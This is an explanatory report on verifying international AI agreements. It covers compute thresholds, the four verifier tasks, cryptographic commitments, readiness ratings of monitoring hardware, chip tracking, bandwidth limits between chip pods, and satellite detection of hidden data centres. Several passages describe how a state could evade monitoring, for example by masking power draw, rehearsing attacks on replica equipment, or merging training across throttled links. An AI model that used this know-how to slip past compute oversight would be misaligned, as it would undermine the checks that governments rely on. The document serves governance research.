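# Research priorities and readiness of technical verification for international AI agreements

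## What an AI agreement would ask inspectors to verify

Verification is how each party to an international agreement checks that the others keep to it. The United States and China might agree, for example, that neither will train an AI system with more than a set amount of computation, or that each will run only models on an approved list. Each would then want to know whether the other was cheating, but neither would let foreign inspectors copy its models, read its code or look through the data of its companies and armed forces.

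Drafts of both rules exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the first. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP (a count of arithmetic operations, explained below), requires approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller runs. It also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The training limit is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, would have exceeded it, as it took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

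Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* includes the approved-list rule among the sample terms it uses to work out what a monitoring system must be able to do. Under this rule, a model must be on the list before it is deployed, even inside the company that made it. Governments are far from agreeing to either text. When Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should stay in charge of military AI, neither side explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

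### Training, inference and the chips that do both

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running data through the model and adjusting them; fine-tuning is a shorter round of adjustment afterwards. Inference is using the finished model to answer questions or do work. All three consist mostly of multiplications and additions, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). As *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes, an agreement can set its threshold in total FLOP, which limits the size of a training run, or in FLOP per second, which limits the speed of a machine.

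AI chips are processors built for this arithmetic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), whose framework this section follows, calls computing "large-scale" when it would take thousands of high-end AI chips several months. It puts the top speed of an H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while a thousand would need twelve days. That is why the draft agreement covers clusters and exempts small collections of chips.

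The chips sit in data centres, where an inspector could use a monitoring device on either of two kinds of link. Fast internal links carry the intermediate results that chips must constantly exchange when many of them work on one model. Slower external links carry requests in and answers out.

Computing is also the easiest ingredient of AI to count. Weights, data and algorithms take up almost no space, and electricity has many other uses, whereas high-end AI chips are specialised and fill buildings. But an inspector learns less from finding chips than from finding fissile material, because computing has far more legitimate uses, as Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Finding ten thousand AI chips does not by itself show that anything illegal is happening.

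### Four tasks for the verifier

Baker and colleagues borrow two words from computer security. The prover is the party whose computing is under scrutiny, and the verifier is the party that checks the prover's claims. In a US-China agreement each state would be both. The process begins with declarations: the prover reports, confidentially, which large clusters of AI chips it has and what it used them for, down to the weights, the training data and the code. The verifier must then establish that the declarations are correct and that they are complete. Baker and colleagues adapted this division from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and they split each half in two:

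- 1A. Declared work is what the prover says it is. A company declares that it trained a model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the limit, on a listed set of data. The verifier has to find out whether that code and data really produce that model, or whether the true run was ten times larger.
- 1B. Declared models have the required properties. A declaration can be perfectly honest and the model still illegal, for instance because its training data include prohibited biological sequences or because it gives too much help in a weapons test.
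- 2A. Known data centres do no unreported work. An operator reports three months of answering customers' questions, while a third of the chips spent those months training something else.
- 2B. No hidden data centres exist. A state declares every large cluster on its territory except one, which might stand alone in a warehouse or behind a wall in a declared facility. Chips scattered over many small sites count too if one party controls them.

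If all four hold, no large-scale violation is left over, because every large use of computing is either declared and lawful or absent. The scheme also has an uncomfortable consequence. A rational cheat goes where detection is least likely, so a system that catches violations of 1A, 1B and 2A nineteen times in twenty, and hidden data centres one time in five, catches cheats about one time in five. Money spent on the three strong tasks changes nothing. (The rule ignores a prover who cheats a little on several tasks at once; Baker and colleagues suggest setting each task's threshold lower to leave a margin.)

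The approved-list rule requires all four tasks, but some rules require fewer. A cap on how many AI chips a state may own requires only task 2B, because inspectors don't need to know what the chips are doing. A promise to run a particular model for a foreign customer requires only task 1A.

Tasks 2A and 2B pose a difficulty that the other two do not, because the verifier has to confirm that something does not exist. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the finite stock of chips makes this somewhat easier, because the more chips a verifier can tie to declared work, the fewer remain for anything else. This accounting fails if a state makes chips in secret. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful overall, and describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which might cover all four tasks.

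### Why watching is not enough

Satellite pictures and power records can show that a data centre exists and roughly how big it is, which helps with task 2B. They reveal almost nothing about what it computes, because the same chips can train a banned model one week and run an approved one the next. Testing a rival's public chatbots would reveal little more, because a state that breaks the agreement has no reason to release the resulting model.

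*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a meter on the power supply could rule out. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values and the voltage, all of which the operator controls, so very different workloads can draw identical power. On Nvidia's A100 chips, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the machine could have done in the period. (The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.) That is a worst-case bound, but a schedule designed to match the energy use of honest work still hid at least 0.41 times what the machine could have done. The bound fell to 0.059 only when the verifier could also re-run the declared work, under the tightest restrictions the paper considers.

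Giving inspectors access to the machines would let them verify far more, but it would also risk exposing secrets, which states have refused to accept before. Harack and colleagues note that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol partly because effective checks would have exposed the biotechnology industry's trade secrets. In AI, inspectors have secrets to protect too. Harack (2026) observes in *AI Verification* that a test of whether a model knows how to make biological weapons may contain that knowledge, and that an inspected party that has seen the test can train a model to pass it.

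A commitment partly solves this problem. It uses a hash function, which turns data of any size into a short string. Even the smallest change to the data produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly recover the data from the string or find other data that produce the same string. Handing over the string therefore commits a party to the data without revealing them.

In Cankaya's design, a network tap (a device that copies the traffic on a data link) hashes what passes in and out of the prover's machines. Both parties store the hashes, but only the prover keeps the traffic. At any later time, the verifier can pick some hashes at random, and the prover must feed the matching records into an auditing environment, an isolated set of computers that releases only an agreed verdict. Those computers hash the records again to confirm that they are the originals, re-run the declared computation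 to check its result, and test whether the computation follows the rules. If the prover cannot produce the records, it fails the check.

Inspectors can keep the number of checks small by choosing records at random. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, one record in a thousand is false, and 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

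A commitment makes later changes to data detectable, but it does not show that the data were accurate in the first place. A prover that commits to a forged log can produce the same forged log a year later, which is why the design captures real traffic and re-runs the work. A machine that no tap covers leaves no hashes. Commitments are therefore most useful for tasks 1A and 1B. They help with 2A only to the extent that taps cover every route by which data can leave the building, and they do not help with 2B.

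### An opponent who must stay hidden

Cankaya makes worst-case assumptions about both sides. The prover is a government acting together with all its domestic companies. The verifier is another such alliance that wants to use inspections to steal the prover's weights, code and data. Both have the most advanced hacking abilities in the world. Probably no monitoring system would survive if such an opponent could attack openly and as often as it liked, but a state that wants to stay in an agreement cannot do that.

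Cryptographers call this kind of opponent a covert adversary. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, placed it between two older models: the semi-honest party, which follows the procedure but tries to learn more than it should, and the malicious party, which will do anything. A covert adversary will also do anything, provided it does not get caught. They thought this a fair description of much behaviour in business, politics and diplomacy. Their protocols do not prevent cheating, but they guarantee that the honest side detects any attempt with at least a known probability, called the "deterrence factor". Designers can raise this probability, but doing so makes the protocol less efficient.

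Cankaya carries the idea over to treaties. Cheating does not pay when

*p* × *C* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of being caught and *G* the expected gain. If *p* is one half, being caught has to cost more than twice what cheating would bring; at 5 per cent it has to cost more than twenty times as much. Repetition favours the verifier. A trick with a 5 per cent risk of exposure each time has about a 95 per cent chance of coming to light within sixty uses, if the risks are independent.

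They may not be, because, as Cankaya concedes, a state can build a replica of the monitoring equipment, rehearse its attacks in secret and use only the ones that work. The other two terms are even less certain. *C* depends on how the other parties would respond, through sanctions, export controls or withdrawal from the agreement, which engineers cannot control. *G* could be enormous. A government that expects one hidden training run to bring lasting military superiority may accept almost any risk of exposure, so the inequality offers little reassurance about that government. Cankaya leaves open how much hidden computing it would take to gain such an advantage.

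Deterrence also works less well against a verifier that steals secrets than against a prover that cheats. Aumann and Lindell distinguish protocols in which a cheater who is caught learns nothing from weaker ones in which the cheater keeps what it took, which they compare to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. Detecting the theft of model weights does not recover them, so a prover will want equipment that stops secrets from leaving.

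### Faults that look like violations

If a re-run does not reproduce the declared result, the prover may have lied, but a cosmic ray may also have flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software may have misjudged an unusual case. The mismatch looks the same in all three cases. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem, and it weakens deterrence in two ways. A cheat who can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction has less to fear from being caught, and if the verifier treats every malfunction as a breach, false accusations will cause the agreement to collapse.

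Mismatches can have many innocent causes. Computers round off numbers, so adding the same figures in a different order can give a slightly different total, and chips do not always add in the same order. Some models also process a request differently depending on which other requests arrive with it. Baker and colleagues list six such causes for inference and think that fairly simple measures can remove each one, such as fixing the order of operations or re-running whole batches.

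Hardware faults can also cause false alarms. Baker and colleagues cite studies from 2011 and 2015 that found up to one and up to thirty memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. At those rates, 100,000 chips running all year would have somewhere between one and twenty-six errors. The studies predate today's AI chips and cover only memory, so the true number could be quite different. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day, so even one false alarm per million checks would give the two governments false alarms to dispute every day.

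Better engineering can reduce false alarms, but someone still has to decide how to handle the rest. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspect site more closely, then demand more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, it could ask the prover to switch off some or all of its clusters until the matter is clear. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on such a procedure, one that reliably ends in a finding of either error or malice, but does not say what it should contain.

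Inspectors may prove a violation without establishing who committed it. It could be a customer who rented the chips, the company that runs the data centre, or the government behind them both. Baker and colleagues would address this by requiring host governments to report violations. A host government can be expected to notice a breach on its own territory before foreign inspectors do, and if it doesn't report a breach it knows about, the other parties can treat it as an accomplice.

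## How to judge whether a verification technique is ready

A verification technique is ready when governments could sign an agreement that depends on it. Hardly any of the techniques that researchers propose for AI are ready yet, but they fall short for different reasons, and a word like "feasible" doesn't tell a funder what is missing. For example, inspectors could put cameras over a rack of chips next month if a government let them in, but even with permission they couldn't use a tamper-proof counter of operations inside the chip, because nobody has built one.

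Four questions keep the reasons apart:

1. Has it worked in a laboratory? Someone has built it and run it on real AI work. A design on paper does not count.
2. Has it survived attack by a capable team? People who did not build it, with the skill and access of the expected opponent, have tried to defeat it and failed.
3. Can it go onto the chips that exist? Millions of AI chips are already in service, and a feature that only the next generation will have does nothing about them.
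4. Would both sides accept it? The prover must believe that it leaks no secrets, and the verifier must believe its results.

The answer to each question can be yes, partly, no or untested. "Untested" is different from "no" because a device that nobody has attacked may turn out to be sound, though the parties to an agreement can't rely on that. A technique with three good answers and one bad one is not ready unless something else makes up for the bad one.

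For workload classification, the first question has a good answer but the second does not yet. The technique uses software to guess what chips are doing from signs such as power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that such software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. The operators in those tests were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the software on operators who are.

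Other techniques do well on the third question and badly on the second. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss using a firmware update to add an operating licence to today's chips, which would then need a regulator's signature to keep working (firmware is the low-level software that runs a device). No hardware would need replacing, but Scher and Thiergart think the licence very unlikely to withstand tampering by a state. They suggest that cameras and seals might make it secure enough, since a state would then have to open the chips in view of the inspectors. It therefore often makes more sense to grade a combination of techniques than a single one.

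What counts as "capable" depends on the opponent. Ansari distinguishes between companies that want to evade a rule, well-funded groups outside government, and states. A company would mostly tamper with software. A well-funded group could buy equipment that extracts keys by measuring a chip's power use, and a state could take chips apart in a specialist laboratory or plant a flaw in them during manufacturing. A grade on the second question therefore has to specify the opponent, which for a US-China agreement is a state.

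The fourth question comes from nuclear arms control, where engineers divide it into certification and authentication. Certification is how the host country satisfies itself that a device is safe and reveals nothing outside the agreement, and authentication is how the inspecting country satisfies itself that the data are true (Brotz 2019, *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*). Both require that the device do what the parties agreed and nothing more. An inspector can check a simple device by eye or with an X-ray, but not one that runs software. It also matters who had the device last. If the host buys an ordinary commercial instrument and has it ready before the inspectors arrive, the inspectors must treat it as the host's own equipment. By that rule, almost every AI chip in a verified data centre is the prover's equipment.

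### What the nine readiness levels leave out

Engineers usually describe maturity with technology readiness levels (TRLs). A NASA researcher devised the first version, with seven levels, in 1974, according to GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020). (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits US federal spending.) The scale now has nine levels, which the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) reproduces for arms control:

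| Level | What someone has shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles |
| 2 | A concept or application |
| 3 | Proof of concept |
| 4 | A component that works in the laboratory |
| 5 | A laboratory-scale version that works |
| 6 | A pilot-scale prototype in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A full-scale prototype in a relevant environment |
| 8 | The completed system, in tests |
| 9 | The system in operation |

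Each higher level requires a more complete device in more realistic conditions. GAO wants a technology to reach at least level 6, and preferably 7, before product development begins. GAO does not treat the level as a measure of risk.

Readiness levels work well for a telescope, but they include no step in which somebody tries to defeat the technology, as a state might do with a verification device. GAO does ask assessors to re-examine proven technology when its use changes, so a security feature at level 9 in commercial cloud computing would not keep that rating if it were used to check whether the data center's owner was complying with an agreement. An assessor could go further and count a hostile host as part of the operating environment. Even then, level 9 could mislead, because a technology reaches it by operating successfully, and a monitoring device that a state has secretly defeated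 looks as if it is working.

Before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decides whether to authorise a new instrument, prototypes go through field tests in working nuclear facilities, and then an independent team looks for vulnerabilities. The team must come from a different member state's support programme than the one developing the device. *Cybersecurity for Safeguards* (Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, 2017) describes this process and recommends a new review after every later modification. The process often takes several years, so a newly authorised device may have defences designed against older attacks.

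### Two published sets of ratings

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of dozens of measures, from chip registries to satellite pictures. "High" means they know of no major technological hurdle, or as they put it, "the world basically knows how to do this". "Medium" means a measure needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably supply in a year. "Low" means a measure either requires a very difficult technological project or is particularly hard to get governments to accept.

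For all of these estimates, Scher and Thiergart assume worldwide political will like that of the United States after the 11 September 2001 attacks. They also assume that it would be easy to find the people needed to put a measure into practice, who might number in the thousands. They call these assumptions very optimistic and the estimates quick and preliminary, and they have low confidence in most of the estimates.

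Because of this assumption, the ratings mostly leave out the fourth question. Inspectors' cameras inside data centres get a High, although Scher and Thiergart acknowledge elsewhere that inspections would be politically difficult. The ratings are also a weak guide to the second question. Locating chips by satellite positioning (GPS) gets a Medium despite a note that GPS is easy to fake, and so does the firmware licence that would probably not stop a state. A Medium is best read as a guess at how much work a technique would take to build, not how well it would resist attempts to defeat it.

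Ansari's taxonomy, from April 2026, covers 20 hardware mechanisms and ties its four tiers to the nine levels. Seven of the mechanisms monitor computing, six verify claims about it, and seven enforce rules. Several mechanisms appear in more than one tier because a simple version exists but a stronger one does not.

| Tier | Levels | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Cloud providers' usage records; workload classification with cooperative operators; coarse power monitoring; trade data on chips; physical inspection; refusing customers cloud access; export controls; reporting of large training runs; restrictions on chipmaking equipment |
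| Near-term: engineering but no fundamental research | 4–6 | Workload classification that resists evasion; power monitoring that singles out AI; identity checks on cloud customers; chip registries; software that locates chips; signed statements from commercial chips; limits on cluster size; full control of chip production |
| Requires research and development | 2–3 | Counters of operations on the chip; signed statements about AI workloads; proofs of training; FlexHEGs (secure processors in protective enclosures beside AI chips); location hardware that resists tampering; signed statements that withstand states; off-switches in chips; remote disabling; licences that the hardware enforces |
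| Speculative | 1 | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties; networking limits inside the chip; remote disabling, as a political matter |

Ansari rated each mechanism by the most advanced state documented in the public literature, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The ratings are one author's judgement, without a panel of experts, and secret work may be further along. Ansari's expectation that classification that resists evasion needs only engineering looks optimistic, because better software cannot overcome the limits that Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in power readings.

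Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least developed. Ansari lists six core parts of a treaty system: counters on the chip, proofs of training, FlexHEGs, off-switches, physical inspection and control of the chip supply chain. The first four still require research, although off-switches enforce rules and do not verify anything. The last two are wholly or partly deployable already. Ansari also rates power monitoring and chip registries highly for treaties, and neither is far from use. So the finding holds only for some mechanisms. Governments already have, or could soon have, several ways to find out where chips are, but they lack a way to establish what the chips compute when a determined state is trying to defeat the checks.

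The two sets of ratings broadly agree. Both rate physical inspection as feasible now and FlexHEGs as some way from ready. This agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent ratings would provide, because both draw on the same few technical reports about security features in chips.

Nuclear arms control researchers have had decades longer than AI researchers to develop verification techniques, and they still can't compare them easily. In *Facilitating International Cooperation through a Metrics Framework for Comparative Assessment*, Bonin, Uribe and colleagues (2020) write that the field has no equivalent of "miles per gallon" for judging whether a new device improves on the last. They describe IAEA safeguards as a partial exception. IAEA inspectors use a "significant quantity", the minimum amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb, and have set figures for how quickly and reliably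 they should notice its loss. An agreed amount of hidden computing would serve the same purpose for AI. The 16 H100s in the 2025 draft agreement are one candidate, but no government has adopted that figure. Until governments agree on one, whether a technique is "good enough" on any of the four questions remains a matter of judgement.

### Signed statements as a worked example

Confidential computing, which keeps a computation private from the machine's operator, also lets a chip sign a statement of what software it has loaded. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how the recipient of a statement from an Nvidia Hopper chip can confirm that the chip is genuine and running in confidential mode. The statement contains a one-time number, so nobody can pass off an old statement as new. A verifier could in principle use such statements to check that a data centre runs only approved programs, without seeing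 the prover's data.

Confidential computing has worked both in the laboratory and outside it, and cloud companies sell it as a service. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7 per cent for a small language model answering questions, and almost none for larger models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems of several chips that also encrypt the links between them. The main limitation Ansari saw in April, that the protection covered only one chip at a time, was therefore out of date by August.

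However, the signature covers only the software that the machine loaded at launch, which is less than an agreement needs. To learn how many operations a training run used, or on which data, the verifier also needs approved software that records those facts reliably across thousands of chips. Ansari lists that use among the mechanisms that still require research. The grade is "yes" for identifying software and "partly" for checking a declared training run.

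For confidential computing, the answer to the second question is no when the opponent is a state that holds the chips. Its designers have generally chosen speed over resistance to physical attack, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, so a buyer has to judge separately whether whoever holds the machine can be trusted. A bank that rents computers from a cloud company can accept this because it trusts the company to guard the building. In an arms control inspection, the company guarding the building may be working with the government under suspicion. Researchers with physical access have already broken commercial versions of the technology.

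The answer to the third question, whether the technique works on existing chips, is partly yes. Recent Nvidia data-centre chips have the function, but Nvidia builds the keys into the hardware at manufacture, so an operator can't add them to a chip made without them. Scher and Thiergart think that a version that can withstand a state may need new chips, and Baker and colleagues warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that insecure chips may need replacing. A version strong enough to pass the second question could therefore fail the third for some years.

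The two sides probably would not both accept the technique in its present form. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that anyone who relies on the signature has to trust the vendor's system of keys. If China were inspecting an American data centre, it would have to believe that Nvidia, an American company, had never helped the US government forge a statement. If the United States were inspecting Nvidia chips in China, it could trust the keys more easily, but China would want proof that the chips contained no hidden way to pass on its secrets. If the chips were Chinese-made, the two countries would have the same worries in reverse.

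The signature also doesn't show where the chip is. A prover could answer the inspectors' request from a compliant machine in another building while the racks they were inspecting did something else. Inspectors would need another way to tie each statement to a particular chip, such as a seal on the machine or a measurement of how quickly it replies.

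## What could be verified with technology that exists today

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, and the smallest workable regime depends on access at nearly every step. Inspectors with access to a rack can count its chips, seal them, film them or switch them off without needing digital signatures from the chips. Governments could begin doing this almost immediately, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work.

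### From declaration to shutdown

The regime begins with each state reporting which sites house AI chips, how many chips of each type they hold and who owns them. States update this registry whenever chips change owners or move. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up such a registry in under a year, although nobody they know of has tracked the existing chips centrally. Once the registry exists, any chip missing from it is a violation, though the registry does not prove compliance on its own. Scher and Thiergart also suggest moving AI chips into a small number of buildings so that inspectors have fewer places to visit. Companies would still own their chips and use them remotely.

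Next, inspectors visit the sites, compare a random sample of chips with the state's list and put numbered tags on the chips they find. If one listed chip in a hundred is missing, checking 300 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of discovering at least one missing chip. The tags stop an operator from showing the same chips at two sites. A successful count shows that the declared chips were where the state reported them on the day of the visit, but it can't detect chips that the state left off the list.

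Cameras and seals can monitor a site between inspectors' visits. The IAEA already uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear sites around the world, according to its own figures, quoted by Scher and colleagues. In a data centre, cameras would show whether anyone moved a chip or changed the cabling, and seals would show whether anyone opened a machine, provided the seals can withstand tampering by a state's specialists. This equipment would not show what the chips are computing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues suggest that the cameras be tamper-evident and that inspectors check them on site. Scher and Thiergart allow one to five years for the whole package of seals, packaging and video, since some versions would require new chips.

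Inspectors who stay at a site can do more than those who visit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites this as a precedent for placing auditors inside AI companies. In a data centre, resident inspectors could trace cables, open racks at random and compare the building with its plans to check for hidden rooms. This work is slow and expensive, and Ansari notes that inspections alone cannot provide continuous monitoring, so cameras would still be necessary.

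Host governments may resist on-site inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to such inspections blocked arms control agreements during the Cold War, and that the IAEA's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency's founding. To protect trade secrets, it recommends inspecting only the largest clusters, and perhaps only randomly chosen racks. That would be easier to negotiate, but compliance at smaller sites would depend on their owners' honesty.

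The last step covers chips that the inspectors still can't check. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, operators would power down these chips, and inspectors would continuously confirm that they stayed off. Confirming that chips are off is the strongest result the regime can deliver, because a power meter easily shows whether a data centre is running, even though it can't show whether the work is training or something else. If all the chips are in a few buildings, an operator can cut the power to each building from a single point.

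Shutdown is expensive because the same chips run services that people use every day. It is also reversible. A state that expelled the inspectors and restarted 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations within a month if the chips ran at a fifth to a half of their top speed. Other governments would know at once that something was wrong, but they would have little time to respond.

### Cutting the links between groups of chips

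A middle option between switching chips off and trusting their operator is to let the chips run but make it hard for them to train a model together. A large training run divides its data among thousands of chips. After each batch of data, every group of chips has a proposed adjustment for each weight in the model, and the groups must average these adjustments before they continue. Answering a question doesn't require this exchange, because one group can hold the whole model.

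Scher and Thiergart work through an example using "pods", groups of 128 H100s with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. A pod has enough chips to run a large model efficiently. Their figures come mostly from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Training produces a two-byte adjustment for each weight, so a full set is about 810 gigabytes. A pod processes its share of a batch in 6.2 seconds, so it would have to send and receive 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds to avoid slowing down training.

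Training updates need about 1.5 million times as much capacity as text. The model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so 17 bits can identify any one of them. A pod can read about 40,000 tokens, or 85 kilobytes, a second.

| Traffic per pod, in one direction | Rate per second |
|---|---|
| Updates in ordinary training | 131 gigabytes |
| Updates in low-communication training | 13.1 megabytes |
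| Proposed limit on the link | 125 kilobytes |
| Text going in | 85 kilobytes |
| Text coming out | 17 kilobytes |

The second row shows why the limit has to be so low. In low-communication training, each pod trains alone for many steps before the pods merge their results, and the operator compresses what they exchange. Scher and Thiergart assume that less frequent merging and compression each reduce traffic a hundredfold. They base this on experiments in which a model with 150 million weights trained about as well as usual with 500 steps between merges, while a model with 1.1 billion did slightly worse than usual with 125. The best compression result, a factor of 117, came from fine-tuning only. They acknowledge that multiplying the two savings is a rough guess, but it shrinks the gap between updates and text from a factor of 1.5 million to about 150.

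A limit of 125 kilobytes a second would still slow this kind of training about a hundredfold. Another hundredfold improvement in the methods would remove most of that protection. Scher and Thiergart think it unlikely that the gap will close, and compressing text, perhaps to less than a bit per token, would also allow a lower limit. But researchers continue to reduce the bandwidth that training needs. In simulations, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) found that its method needed orders of magnitude less bandwidth than ordinary training, and presents it as a way to use spare chips in different regions.

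A cheater might instead split the model so that each pod holds a few layers and passes intermediate results to the next. Scher and Thiergart calculate that, with 128 pods and a model designed for the purpose, the link between pods would allow 12.5 tokens a second. Hundredfold compression would raise that to 1,250, far below the 2.6 million tokens a second that the real Llama run processed.

However, the scheme doesn't stop one pod from training alone. A pod of 128 H100s running at between a fifth and a half of its top speed would reach 10²⁴ operations in three to eight months. The link limit therefore can't enforce the threshold in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, at least with pods of this size. It works much better against bigger models, since one pod would need roughly nine to twenty-three years to train Llama 3.1 405B.

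At the limit of 125 kilobytes a second, loading that model into a pod would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest opening a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. A dishonest operator could use those openings to merge the pods' training results. The training would probably go badly, because the pods would have taken about 28,000 steps since the last merge, far more than the 500 in the experiments. Inspectors would still want to check what passed through the connection.

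Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards the successes, is harder to stop because much of the computing is ordinary inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that restricting communication links might barely slow it. Such limits work best on the first, data-heavy stage of training, which makes up a smaller share of training as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

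Scher and Thiergart estimate that the engineering needed to install the limit would take less than two years, mostly for network equipment whose speed inspectors can verify. Unplugging cables would be enough at first. Inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody had hidden a second connection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a looser version, an adjustable cap on how many chips can connect or on their total bandwidth.

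### Looking for sites that nobody declared

Everything so far concerns chips that inspectors know about. To find other chips, governments can look for the buildings that house them, the electricity they use or gaps in the sales records.

Cooling equipment is the clearest sign of a data centre from above. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Such a site could fit into 2,000 square metres, but it would need a row of large cooling towers, which would stand out because only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have even one. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

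The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes largely from one image classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may do better than the classifier. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

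Electricity records help somewhat in finding data centres, which draw a steady load day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. However, smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load, and the United States alone has at least 137 such mines. A 100-kilowatt cluster blends in with millions of shops, cold stores and telephone exchanges. The search also needs the local power company's cooperation, and an operator can stay out of the company's records by generating its own power. Eavesdropping on networks is no more promising, because a training run's heavy traffic stays inside the building. Vibration sensors might confirm a suspected underground site, but they have to be close to it.

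Sales records cover more chips than satellites do. A public catalogue by the research group Epoch AI located sites housing 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It covered only large sites visible in public sources, so a determined search would find more. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That number is only a very loose upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

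New chips are much easier to track. Fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced ones, three companies make the special memory they need, and a single company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore follow each chip from the factory to its data centre. If they did so reliably, they would need to search only for chips made before the agreement, so Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips over searching for buildings.

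Koopmanschap and Barten argue that detection of hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail as AI needs less computing. Inspectors monitor every chip in a declared building, so the number of chips a violation requires matters less there. Chip production will probably remain concentrated for years. But a hidden site becomes harder to recognise as it shrinks, and more ordinary buildings could house it. They assume that inspectors can control declared sites, with shutdown as the fallback. If governments refuse to switch chips off, monitoring of declared sites could fail first, since most of the tools for it are unfinished.

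The time available to detect a hidden cluster before it breaks an agreement depends on the agreement's training limit. The drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s running at between a fifth and a half of its top speed would need three to eight years to reach 10²⁷, four to ten months to reach 10²⁶, and one to three days to reach 10²⁴. Satellites could therefore be useful for enforcing the highest limit but almost useless for enforcing the lowest.

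A disclosure in December 2026 suggests that the lower limits matter more than many had assumed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by a co-founder of Anthropic who is its chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A site barely large enough for satellites to find reliably could train a similar model in less than a year if its operators knew Anthropic's methods. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that a 10²⁶ threshold could miss capable models and that Anthropic had recommended 10²⁵ for domestic regulation since June.

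On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computing. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much computing the more dangerous abilities require. The word "most" means that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. That may prevent a hidden site from training models as strong as the best of 2026 for a while, but the same improvements in method will eventually lower the requirement for them too.

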